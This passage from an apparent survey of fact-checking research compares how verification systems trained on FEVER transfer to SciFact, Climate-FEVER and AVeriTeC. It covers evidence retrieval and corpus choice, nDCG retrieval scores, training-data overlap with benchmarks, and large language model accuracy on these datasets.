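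Training on FEVER did not help models choose evidence sentences in SciFact. A sentence selector trained on FEVER had an F1 of 79.9% on FEVER's test set but 48.4% on SciFact, and adding FEVER to the SciFact training data slightly lowered the SciFact score. The sentences the FEVER-trained selector missed generally contained scientific vocabulary, which Wikipedia introductions on popular subjects seldom use.

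A later experiment suggests that difficulty finding the evidence is a second cause. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, on FEVER's SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims to give a label and list the evidence sentences. The model found 85.1% of the gold sentences in FEVER but only 42.8% in SciFact.

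Deng and colleagues then used three other language models to search the FEVER training examples for evidence that annotators had not recorded, and added the sentences that most of the models agreed on. The expanded data contained no more science than the original, but after training on it, the model found 75.3% of SciFact's gold sentences. Precision fell from 72.0% to 64.9%. FEVER's annotators often recorded only one of several suitable sentences, so the first model had probably learned to select too few. For a model of this size, that seems to have mattered more than unfamiliar vocabulary.

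Poor sentence selection also affects SciFact's official scores. When Wadden and colleagues supplied the right abstracts, their FEVER-trained system had an abstract-level F1 of 66.3% for labels alone, not far below VeriSci's 74.7%. When the systems also had to return a proper rationale, the FEVER-trained one scored 51.8% and VeriSci 72.7%. The FEVER-trained system therefore often gave the right label but pointed to the wrong sentences. When both had to find the abstracts with the same search method, the FEVER-trained system scored 36.4% and VeriSci 46.5%.

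### Eleven datasets compared

Pan and colleagues converted eight datasets to a common format of claim, evidence and label. Three of them, FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact, had two versions, one with selected sentences as evidence and one with longer text, which made 11 versions in all. The team trained RoBERTa-large on each version and tested it on the others. They supplied the evidence each time, so the experiment covers only the verdict step.

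The next table gives macro-F1 for the versions with selected sentences. The two-label experiments exclude NEI claims from both training and testing. The last row gives the expected score for guessing labels at random with equal probability, calculated from the label shares that Pan and colleagues report.

| Training data | Training examples, three labels | Climate-FEVER, three labels | SciFact, three labels | Climate-FEVER, two labels | SciFact, two labels |
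|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 145,327 | 48.7% | 56.2% | 80.2% | 87.4% |
| VitaminC | 370,653 | 44.4% | 50.6% | 54.6% | 69.3% |
| Fool Me Twice | none (no NEI claims) | – | – | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 8,370 | 24.2% | 42.0% | 61.8% | 71.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | 6,140 | 62.5% | 39.4% | – | 72.1% |
| SciFact | 868 | 32.5% | 54.3% | 42.5% | – |
| Random guessing | – | 30% | 33% | 48% | 49% |

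When models were not trained on the target dataset itself, training on FEVER gave the best results in all four columns. This surprised Pan and colleagues, because earlier work had criticised FEVER's artificial claims as unlike real misinformation. Transfer to FEVER was poor. With three labels, models trained on Climate-FEVER or SciFact scored about 24.5% on FEVER, compared with 89.3% for a model trained on FEVER. With two labels, the SciFact-trained model scored 33.6% on FEVER, almost exactly what a program would get by giving every claim the same label.

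On SciFact with three labels, Pan and colleagues' FEVER-trained model scored slightly higher than their SciFact-trained model, the opposite of what Wadden and colleagues had found. But the SciFact-trained model was weak, with an F1 of only 18.5% on REFUTED claims, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well training on FEVER prepares a model for scientific claims.

The length of the training evidence greatly affected how well a model worked on another benchmark. A model trained on FEVER with whole paragraphs as evidence scored 85.6% on other FEVER claims of the same kind but 22.1% on SciFact claims with whole abstracts. A model trained on FEVER with selected sentences as evidence scored 45.0% on the same SciFact test, although it had never trained on long evidence. Pan and colleagues suggest that precise evidence makes it easier for a model to learn how a claim relates to a passage.

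### How much of the difficulty comes from NEI?

Without NEI, the FEVER-trained model's score rises by about 31 points on both Climate-FEVER and SciFact. About half of this gain could come from the test being easier, since random guessing also scores 16 to 18 points higher with two labels than with three. The chance correction used for agreement between annotators roughly adjusts for this. For Climate-FEVER, it gives (48.7 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 27%, with three labels and (80.2 − 48) / (100 − 48), or 62%, with two. For SciFact, the corrected scores are 35% and 75%. The two-label scores are still more than twice as high as the three-label ones, and most of this remaining difference must be due to NEI.

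Removing NEI removes both a difficult decision and many doubtful test cases, so the correction cannot show which of the two causes the problem. NEI makes up 64% of Climate-FEVER's sentence pairs, and sentences on which annotators disagreed often have that label.

Pan and colleagues emphasise that models confuse NEI and REFUTED. Models trained on other datasets had an average F1 on REFUTED of 19.7% for Climate-FEVER and 22.2% for SciFact, lower than for either of the other labels. A passage that contradicts a claim can look much like one about something slightly different, as FEVER's rules about Shakira's nationality show.

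### Is FEVER better or only bigger?

FEVER has about 170 times as many training examples as SciFact in this comparison. To check whether FEVER's success came from its size, Pan and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset, using only 800 examples. On the three-label task, the FEVER-trained model's score fell to 13.7% on Climate-FEVER and 19.6% on SciFact. Models trained on claims that were not written for a dataset now transferred slightly better on average than the others. The team concluded that size contributes a lot to generalisation.

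The model trained on 800 FEVER examples scored 16.7% on FEVER, the same score a program would get by giving every claim the same label. Its scores on the other two datasets also match those of a program that always answers SUPPORTED. The model had not learned the task, so this test can't show whether FEVER's claims are good training data relative to their number.

In another experiment, which offers a better control, the team used a random subset of FEVER with as many examples as it had generated by program for each target dataset. The generator produced six claims for each piece of evidence, which would make about 5,200 for SciFact. Using the smaller set lowered the score on SciFact from 56.2% to 47.6%, but the score on Climate-FEVER only from 48.7% to 45.6%. Size clearly helps, though a fraction of FEVER provides much of the benefit. Size isn't the only factor, since VitaminC has more than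 twice as many examples as FEVER but transferred less well.

### Adapting a model to a new dataset

A small number of labelled examples from the target dataset can make a large difference. Pan and colleagues trained models on FEVER and then on 150 examples from the target, 50 for each label. They also tested claims written by a program, one of their two remedies for cases with no labelled data.

| Training data | Climate-FEVER, macro-F1 | SciFact, macro-F1 |
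|---|---|---|
| 150 target examples | 10.8% | 33.4% |
| All target training examples | 62.5% | 54.3% |
| FEVER | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| FEVER, then 150 target examples | 51.8% | 76.4% |
| Part of FEVER, then 150 target examples | 48.1% | 77.4% |
| Generated claims | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Generated claims, then 150 target examples | 52.8% | 59.0% |

On SciFact, 150 examples raised the FEVER-trained model's score by 20 points, and the model trained on only part of FEVER did just as well. The model may already have been able to compare a claim with a passage, and may have needed the examples mainly to learn SciFact's criteria for each label. On Climate-FEVER, the gain was only three points. Its labels are less consistent, so 150 examples are a less reliable guide to its criteria.

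Pan and colleagues trained the language model BART on FEVER to write a claim from a piece of evidence, a desired label and the names the claim should mention. They then used it to generate claims with each label from evidence in the target dataset. They report an average improvement of 24.9% over training on FEVER. Nearly all of it comes from PubHealth, where the score rose from 21.6% to 69.8%. The average improvement across the two versions each of Climate-FEVER and SciFact was about 1.5 points.

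Two experts checked 90 generated claims for each of four datasets and found that about 30% did not have the intended label. Many of these were meant to be REFUTED but were actually NEI, or the reverse. These errors would explain why adding 150 real examples helped much less after training on generated claims than after training on FEVER.

The team's other remedy was to start from a language model already trained on scientific text. They compared BERT with BioBERT, which was trained on biology papers, and SciBERT, which was trained on papers from several fields. Across Climate-FEVER, SciFact and PubHealth, scores improved by an average of 21% with BioBERT and 13% with SciBERT.

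After training on FEVER's selected sentences, BioBERT scored 38.4% on SciFact, slightly below BERT's 39.7%. On Climate-FEVER, which has little to do with biology, BioBERT scored 39.0% and BERT 26.5%. If knowledge of biology explained BioBERT's improvement over BERT, the improvement should have been greatest on SciFact. RoBERTa-large, which had no special scientific training, scored higher than BioBERT on both datasets.

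Researchers can also train a model on several datasets combined, rather than rely on transfer from one. For the automatic scoring of ClimateCheck in 2026, Abu Ahmad and colleagues trained a model on 488,018 examples from five datasets, including FEVER, VitaminC and ClimateCheck itself.

### Subject, source and model

FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact differ in so many ways that when a system trained on one does poorly on another, there is rarely one clear cause. Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, isolated the effect of subject matter. They sorted claims from fact-checking datasets by topic, with 7,900 about politics and 7,900 about miscellaneous subjects. Every claim had two evidence documents and one of two labels. On each topic, a system trained on the other topic did worse than one trained on the same topic.

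The search component, which compared learned numerical representations of claims and documents, ranked evidence less well on a new topic. The verdict component also got worse, even when it received all the right documents. A change of subject is therefore enough to lower performance, even if the format and labelling rules stay the same. Scores can change even more with ready-made systems. The one that Usmanova and colleagues found best on SciFact fell from a macro-F1 of 0.70 there to 0.31 on ClimateCheck.

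Systems transfer best between datasets that share a source. In *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024), a language model trained on FEVEROUS labelled 87.2% of FEVER claims correctly. A model trained on HOVER, whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia pages, reached 89% on FEVEROUS. All three datasets use evidence from Wikipedia and claims that people wrote specifically for them.

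Newer language models have also made FEVER less useful as training data. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) compared ProoFVer and a similar system, QA-NatVer, with a language model not trained on FEVER.

| System | FEVER training examples | Climate-FEVER, macro-F1 | SciFact, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 145,000 | 40.7% | 45.6% |
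| QA-NatVer | 64 | 44.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama3-8B, asked directly for a verdict | none | 51.3% | 52.8% |

ProoFVer had the most FEVER training and the lowest scores, but it also used the oldest language model. The comparison is therefore better evidence of progress in language models than of any harm from training on FEVER. Strong and colleagues add that Llama3's training text, about 15 trillion tokens, may have included some of the test datasets, which would inflate its scores.

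### Correct verdicts without the evidence

Deng and colleagues' FEVER-trained Llama model has the highest transfer scores. With NEI claims left out, it labelled 96.2% of claims correctly on FEVER, 90.0% on SciFact and 84.5% on Climate-FEVER. These scores fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the ability to tell support from refutation transfers well.

Deng and colleagues then checked whether the verdicts depended on the evidence. They removed the sentences the model had cited and asked for a new verdict, repeating this up to four times. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to NEI once it is gone. The FEVER-trained model seldom switched. After the first removal, it still gave the original correct label for about 86% of FEVER claims and 81% of claims in each of the other two datasets.

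Some of these answers may have been justified, because other evidence could remain in the text. But the scores hardly fell further on FEVER and were still above 75% on the other two datasets after four rounds, when little good evidence should have been left. The model was probably using facts it had learned before it was trained on FEVER, or clues in the wording of the claims. It had also never been trained on NEI examples, where the correct response is to withhold a verdict.

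To correct this, Deng and colleagues added a second copy of each training example, with the evidence removed and the label set to NEI. The new model, which also trained on the fuller evidence, nearly always changed its answer when the evidence was removed, on all three datasets. Its ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same on FEVER (95.7%) and SciFact (89.4%) but fell from 84.5% to 74.9% on Climate-FEVER. Many Climate-FEVER claims have evidence for only part of what they assert. A model that has learned to answer NEI when evidence is missing will probably do so for some of these claims, and those answers will be scored as errors.

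## How much depends on finding the evidence?

Most of the transfer experiments supplied the evidence, so they tested only the verdict step. A complete system also has to search for evidence, and it may search the wrong corpus, miss evidence in the right one, or misjudge the evidence it finds. Changing the corpus alone can raise or lower accuracy by 20 points, but many errors remain even when the search succeeds.

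### Changing only the corpus

*The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2022) takes a system trained only on FEVER and varies the texts it searches, keeping the rest fixed. The system ranks documents with BM25 and keeps the top five. A RoBERTa model then scores each sentence in them from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be evidence. A second RoBERTa model uses the five highest-scoring sentences to label the claim.

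The team used four corpora:

- the 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions that come with FEVER
- about 77 million abstracts from all fields of science
- 1.9 million *New York Times* articles published since 2000
- Google, with the preview text of the first ten results as the documents

In a fifth version, the system took the top documents from all four and kept the five best sentences overall. The next table shows the share of claims the system labelled correctly, regardless of the evidence it used. It covers 2,000 FEVER claims, SciFact's 300 development claims and the undisputed claims in Climate-FEVER. The last row is calculated from how often each label occurs.

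| Corpus | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 74% | 39% | 43% |
| Scientific abstracts | 47% | 60% | 45% |
| *New York Times* | 55% | 39% | 43% |
| Google | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| All four together | 75% | 59% | 47% |
| No evidence | 38% | 38% | 34% |
| Always the most common label | 33% | 41% | 47% |

The system had never trained on a scientific claim, but its accuracy on SciFact rose by 21 points when it searched abstracts instead of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it answered NEI (not enough information) for 88% of the claims and did slightly worse than a program that always answers SUPPORTED.

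Some of the remaining errors on SciFact may not be real errors. With the abstracts, the system gave a definite verdict on about two in five NOINFO claims. Other abstracts among the 77 million may settle some of these, just as SciFact-Open's larger corpus contained evidence that SciFact's lacked.

The size of the gain also depends on the system. In the same experiment with KGAT, another FEVER system, switching to abstracts raised accuracy on SciFact only from 41% to 46%.

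The choice of corpus made little difference on Climate-FEVER. Abstracts' two-point lead over Wikipedia is within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for each figure. With any single corpus, the system did worse than it would have by always answering SUPPORTED. Even with abstracts, it answered NEI for about 80% of the claims.

Stammbach and colleagues illustrate the advantage of abstracts with the claim "Global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction", which Climate-FEVER labels SUPPORTED. When the system searched Wikipedia, it retrieved a sentence saying that rising temperatures destroy habitats and endanger species such as the polar bear, a headline about bear hunting, and a sentence about bees. It answered NEI. When it searched the abstracts, it retrieved a prediction that polar bears will largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by mid-century, and answered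 SUPPORTED.

The Wikipedia sentence about habitats already supports much of the claim, and Climate-FEVER's annotators accepted weaker evidence for other claims. The abstracts seem to have helped here by stating the point more strongly, which led a cautious verdict model to label the claim as supported.

The team also tested the system on claims from presidential debates, search-engine queries and the *Fool Me Twice* game. Across all six claim sets and the four separate corpora, the system again tended to answer NEI, doing so for about 62% of the claims that should have been SUPPORTED or REFUTED. When it did give one of those two verdicts on such a claim, it was right about 90% of the time.

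### More text does not always help

Combining all four corpora was no better than using only the closest one. On the three main datasets, the scores differed by one or two points, well within the margin of error. On the search-engine claims, the combination scored 54%, while Google alone scored 61%.

Searching more text can make a system's answer worse. One SciFact claim is that treating kidney patients with their own stem cells causes more opportunistic infections than a standard antibody treatment. When the system searched only abstracts, it found the trial behind the claim, which reported a lower risk of infection, and correctly answered REFUTED. When it searched all four corpora, Google snippets about other drugs ranked highest in the evidence, and it answered NEI.

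A user therefore needs a way to choose a corpus for unlabelled claims. BM25 scores don't help with this, since the average score of the top document had a correlation of −0.05 with accuracy across the 24 combinations of claims and corpus. The large collection of abstracts tended to produce high scores for every kind of claim, probably because a collection that large usually contains some document that shares words with the claim.

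The sentence model's score was a better guide. The average score for the best sentence had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Choosing the corpus with the highest average gave the best accuracy in five of the six sets, and was two points below the best on Climate-FEVER. Choosing a corpus separately for each claim worked less well overall, partly because the system then gave verdicts on claims it should have labelled NEI.

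### Measuring the search by itself

The three datasets are also used to test search alone, without requiring a verdict. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) converted 18 collections to a common format to test search models on subjects they had not been trained on. In the three fact-checking collections, the claim is the query, and the relevant documents are those the dataset links to the claim, whether they support or refute it.

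The standard measure is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. A relevant document at rank *r* earns

1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.43 for fourth. As *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) defines it, nDCG is this total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. The score for a dataset is the average over its claims.

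The claim about the Rodney King riots has two relevant pages. Suppose a search ranks the page on the riots first and the page on Los Angeles County fourth. A perfect ranking would put them first and second, so the score is

(1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.88

If the county page is not in the top ten, the nDCG is 1 / 1.63 = 0.61, but the FEVER score would be zero because the evidence is incomplete. A system can therefore have a high nDCG and still be unable to check many claims.

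Thakur and colleagues compared BM25 with several neural models. Dense models such as DPR, ANCE and TAS-B turn each text into one list of numbers and retrieve the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. ColBERT keeps a separate list for each word, which is called late interaction. A reranker processes the query together with each of BM25's top 100 results and reorders them. Apart from DPR, the neural models were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages.

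| | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,666 | 1,535 | 300 |
| Documents | 5,416,568 | 5,416,593 | 5,183 |
| BM25 | 0.753 | 0.213 | 0.665 |
| DPR | 0.562 | 0.148 | 0.318 |
| ANCE | 0.669 | 0.198 | 0.507 |
| TAS-B | 0.700 | 0.228 | 0.643 |
| ColBERT | 0.771 | 0.184 | 0.671 |
| BM25 with reranker | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.688 |

BM25, a formula that needs no training, beat every dense model on FEVER and SciFact. ANCE and TAS-B beat BM25 by 16 to 18 points on MS MARCO, the dataset they were trained on, but that advantage did not carry over. FEVER's claims also suit keyword search because they name their subject. The reranker was best on all three datasets, but in a speed test on one million documents it took 450 milliseconds per query on a GPU, while BM25 took 20 milliseconds on a CPU.

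Newer models score higher than BM25. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects published SciFact scores, the best of which is 0.725 for BGE-M3, a 2024 model. That is only six points above BM25.

For FEVER and Climate-FEVER, recent scores come from MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), which took over many of BEIR's tests. MTEB's current versions use a smaller set of documents, chosen to include irrelevant ones that are hard to rule out. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with BEIR's. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) tested a range of models on them under the same conditions:

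| Model | FEVER | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5-XXL (2022) | 0.747 | 0.273 |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 0.832 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.873 | 0.425 |
| F2LLM-4B | 0.918 | 0.434 |
| CoFree-4B | 0.925 | 0.466 |

CoFree-4B, the model the paper introduces, first writes a short text explaining what the query is about, then encodes the two together. FEVER is close to solved as a search test. Climate-FEVER scores have risen by 19 points since the 2022 model but are still half as high as FEVER scores.

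### Why Climate-FEVER scores stay low

In 2026, Usmanova and colleagues found low recall on Climate-FEVER with every search method they tried. BM25, for example, returned 10% of the evidence in its first five results and 28% in its first 20. One reason for the low recall is that the claims are long and many-sided.

But part of the problem is how BEIR converted Climate-FEVER. The evidence sentences can come from anywhere in a Wikipedia article, but BEIR reused FEVER's corpus of article introductions and added 25 missing pages. If the evidence for a claim comes from the middle of an article, the search has to find the right page without the sentence that makes it relevant.

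Many of the "relevant" pages are also not evidence. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) counts 4,682 relevant pages for Climate-FEVER. Only about 36% of the dataset's 7,675 sentences, or roughly 2,760, support or refute their claim. Each sentence comes from one page, so at least 1,900 of the relevant pages (41%) must have contributed only sentences that annotators labelled NEI. For the claim about McKitrick and Michaels's paper on urban heat, these would include pages with details of the two men's careers. A search engine loses points for leaving such pages out.

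SciFact seems to have a milder form of this problem. BEIR uses SciFact's 300 development claims and lists 339 relevant abstracts for them, although only 188 of the claims have evidence. BEIR apparently counts a cited abstract as relevant even when the annotators found no evidence in it. That is reasonable for testing whether a search finds the paper a scientist cited, but finding evidence is a different task.

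All three datasets have the opposite error too. Their annotators did not record all the valid evidence, so some relevant documents are unmarked, and BEIR treats every unmarked document as irrelevant. If a search ranks a valid but unmarked page first and the marked one second, it scores 0.63 for that claim instead of 1.

This affects some kinds of search more than others. If a word-based search chose the documents that annotators judged, a dense model that finds good documents with different wording gets no credit for them. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID, a collection of searches for research papers about COVID-19. Annotators had not judged 6.4% of BM25's top ten results, compared with 14.4% of ANCE's and 31.8% of TAS-B's. The team judged 980 missing pairs without knowing which system had found them:

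| System | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 0.677 | 0.735 |

ANCE went from level with BM25 to almost seven points ahead. BEIR did not repeat this check on its fact-checking datasets, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Climate-FEVER is the most likely to have the same bias, because its evidence search began with BM25. Its low scores reflect both real search failures and errors in the answer key, and the available figures do not separate the two.

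### Models that have already trained on FEVER

BEIR was meant as a zero-shot test, in which a model sees no training examples from the dataset, but many models now do see them. The training data in *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* (2026) include 809 relevance judgements from SciFact and 109,810 from FEVER, the same as the combined number of SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims in FEVER's training set. CoFree-4B also trained on part of SciFact's training data. The training claims are separate from the test claims, so this is not cheating, but a model trained on thousands of FEVER claims is no longer being tested on an unfamiliar task.

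MTEB's maintainers therefore publish a zero-shot score for each model, as described by Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*:

zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all benchmark datasets)

A model trained on two of ten datasets scores 80%. Chung and colleagues report that the top models in the older English ranking got there by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar material. At first the public ranking showed only models that scored 100% or had not disclosed their training data. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

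Climate-FEVER overlaps with FEVER in ways that a count of datasets misses. Climate-FEVER has no training set, so few models have trained on it directly. But in BEIR it shares almost its whole corpus with FEVER, and the original search for its evidence used two models trained on FEVER. A search model trained on FEVER may do better on Climate-FEVER partly because it selects the same evidence as those two models.

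It is less clear how much such training inflates the scores. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the wording of test texts and measured how far scores fell. On the English datasets, models with known training overlap lost 0.49 points less than the others, though they should have lost more if they had merely become used to the original wording. The comparison relies on what developers disclosed, so some of the "zero-shot" models may have been trained on the data too.

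LightOn's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* describes another test, a version of BEIR that leaves out every example that matched the company's training data, either exactly or in at least half of its 13-word sequences. Removing examples also changes how hard the test is, so only the ranking of the models is informative. In an earlier, similar comparison, LightOn found that late-interaction models kept or improved their places while dense models dropped in the ranking. LightOn has an interest in this result because it sells search technology and its own best model uses late interaction. However, it removed only the overlap with its own data, which should have put its models at a disadvantage.

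### Following the evidence to the verdict

Neither a search score nor an accuracy score shows why a system reaches a wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded what happened at each step for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. Their system combines BM25 with dense retrieval, reranks the results and passes at most eight passages to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen language model, which acts as the judge. The judge gives a verdict and labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. The system then checks the answer against fixed rules and changes any verdict that breaks one to NEI.

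In the first experiment, the system searched tiny collections made from the annotated evidence. They held 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. The collections were kept small to make searching so easy that any remaining errors had to come from later steps. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these, 62 had evidence, and the judge had received all of it for 56 of them. The most common mistake was to answer NEI when the correct label was SUPPORTED or REFUTED. This happened 33 times with complete evidence. The judge answered NEI in 15 of these cases, and the rules changed its verdict to NEI in the other 18.

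One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the answer to NEI (not enough information), because every SUPPORTED verdict must have a supporting passage and this one had none. Five of the 33 cases contained such a contradiction, and taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have corrected all five.

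Another rule did more damage. When a claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", the system asks the model again whether the passages establish who said what and when. This check overturned ten verdicts, seven of them correct. A claim that 35% of Nigerian revenue "goes to states" triggered it because the system misread "states" as a verb. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by always answering "refuted". They made almost no difference on the FEVER claims.

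Some of the judge's NEI answers are defensible. In one case, it did not count a passage calling a film science fiction as proof that the film is not horror. By FEVER's reasoning about Shakira's nationality, that is the right answer, since a film can be both. Better search cannot resolve cases like this, because the disagreement is about what counts as proof.

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families. Every model answered NEI for some claims that had a definite label. The count ranged from 17 out of 215, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 82. They did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some of these NEI answers may have been right.

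### Searching the full collections

The second experiment used the same claims with realistic collections: all 5.4 million pages of FEVER's Wikipedia corpus and each AVeriTeC claim's archive of web documents. The team also tried three ways of searching more than once. In the first, the model can request a follow-up search if the evidence seems incomplete. In the second, it writes up to three questions and searches for each. In the third, an agent chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

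| Collection and search | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full, one search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Full, one search, second run | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Full, follow-up searches | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Full, list of questions | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Full, agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate methods recovered more than a few of those points. The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, yet its accuracy on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 was the same as in the second run of the single search. It also delivered complete evidence less often, for 43 of the 66 FEVER claims that had evidence, compared with 54 for a single search. On another 714 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single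 search, a difference within the margin of error.

On FEVER, the fall came almost entirely from NEI claims, where correct answers dropped from 24 of 34 in the small collection to 6 in the full one. The system correctly labelled 57 of the 66 claims with evidence in the small collection and 56 in the full one, so the difficulty of finding evidence among millions of passages explains little of the fall. FEVER 2.0 shows the same pattern, with correct NEI answers falling from 25 of 31 to 8.

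In the small collections, most of the NEI claims had no passage on their subject, so the judge could easily label them NEI. The full corpus has plenty of related text, which the judge usually took as supporting or refuting the claim. Thorne and colleagues' verdict model made the same mistake in 2018 after being trained with random sentences for NEI claims. Some of the judge's new verdicts may be correct, because some of FEVER's NEI labels are wrong, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check those verdicts.

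In a comparison of search methods, finding more evidence also failed to produce better verdicts. BM25 alone found complete evidence for 43 of the 66 FEVER claims and the combined search for 54, yet the system's overall accuracy was 66% with BM25 and 62% with the combination. That difference in accuracy is too small to favour BM25.

Search was a bigger problem on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in their archive, and the judge received the full set for just six. Missing pages cannot explain the whole loss, since correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 even among the 39 claims. The judge's task also became harder, because the small collections contained answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind, while the full ones contained ordinary web text.

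These results come from about 100 claims per dataset, and the team had used all 293 claims while developing the system. When the team repeated the single search on the full collections, the judge's verdict changed on 32 claims, although its input had changed for only one. Differences of a few points between search methods therefore mean little, but the drop from small to full collections is too large to be noise. The same 9-billion-parameter model controlled every search, and a larger one might plan searches better.

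## How well do large language models do on these benchmarks?

Accuracy figures for FEVER published in 2026 include 44% and 99.9%. Much of that gap comes from how the models were tested. A model may be given the evidence, search for it or get none, and the test may leave out NEI claims. Usmanova and colleagues held more of these conditions fixed than most studies do, running nine methods on SciFact, Climate-FEVER, ClimateCheck and AVeriTeC. They left out FEVER because it was too large for their computing budget.

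### Nine methods on four datasets

Five of the methods use no evidence. One guesses at random. Two use logistic regression, which learns how strongly each word in a claim points to each label, and differ only in whether they weight words by TF-IDF or BM25. The other two, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, are small language models trained on each dataset's claims.

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had no such training. The team tested versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each with the claim alone and with evidence found by BM25. The last two methods, CTU AIC and SANCTUARY, are complete systems with their own search. They came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest.

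The table gives macro-F1. SciFact and ClimateCheck have three labels, while Climate-FEVER and AVeriTeC have four.

| Method | Evidence | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 33.2% | 21.8% | 32.8% | 23.3% |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | No | 39.6% | 36.8% | 59.5% | 37.1% |
| Logistic regression, BM25 | No | 42.3% | 38.6% | 56.9% | 32.1% |
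| DistilRoBERTa | No | 42.5% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 37.4% |
| Longformer | No | 43.8% | 29.2% | 60.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama 8B | No | 38.6% | 30.1% | 46.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 70B | No | 39.3% | 17.5% | 44.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama 8B | Yes | 41.1% | 36.3% | 28.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 44.9% | 34.7% | 32.0% | 43.2% |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 70.0% | 38.9% | 31.4% | 48.2% |
| CTU AIC | Yes | 48.2% | 33.6% | 28.7% | 37.1% |

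SciFact is the only benchmark on which one method, SANCTUARY, does far better than the rest. SANCTUARY and CTU AIC were about equally good at recognising SUPPORTED claims. They differed most on NOINFO claims, where SANCTUARY had an F1 of 0.67 and CTU AIC 0.18. SANCTUARY's lead doesn't come from finding more evidence, since it had 65% of the relevant abstracts among its first five results and CTU AIC had 73%.

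On Climate-FEVER, SANCTUARY did no better than logistic regression without evidence. Usmanova and colleagues list the dataset as having 7,675 claims, but that is the number of claim-sentence pairs. Most of the accuracies they report are consistent with a test set of 154 claims, a tenth of the dataset's 1,535, so they probably used the labels of whole claims. CTU AIC had the best accuracy, 45.2%, while always answering SUPPORTED would give about 43%. With 154 claims, the margin of error is eight points either way, so none of the nine methods was clearly better than always answering SUPPORTED.

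The ranking also depends on the measure. SANCTUARY labelled 70.9% of AVeriTeC claims correctly, compared with 60.6% for CTU AIC. But under the 2024 contest rule, which also requires adequate evidence, SANCTUARY scored 22.0% and CTU AIC 53.6%.

### Doubts about the ClimateCheck results

SANCTUARY's fall from 70.0% on SciFact to 31.4% on ClimateCheck is one of the study's main findings, but the second figure may be wrong. It should equal the average of SANCTUARY's scores on the three labels, which the paper lists as 0.71 on SUPPORTED, 0.45 on REFUTED and 0.37 on NEI. That average is 51%. The same calculation gives 50% for Llama 70B with evidence, compared with 32.0% in the main table. For SANCTUARY on the other three datasets, the label scores and the main table agree closely. The drop from SciFact to ClimateCheck is still large, but it may be half as large as reported.

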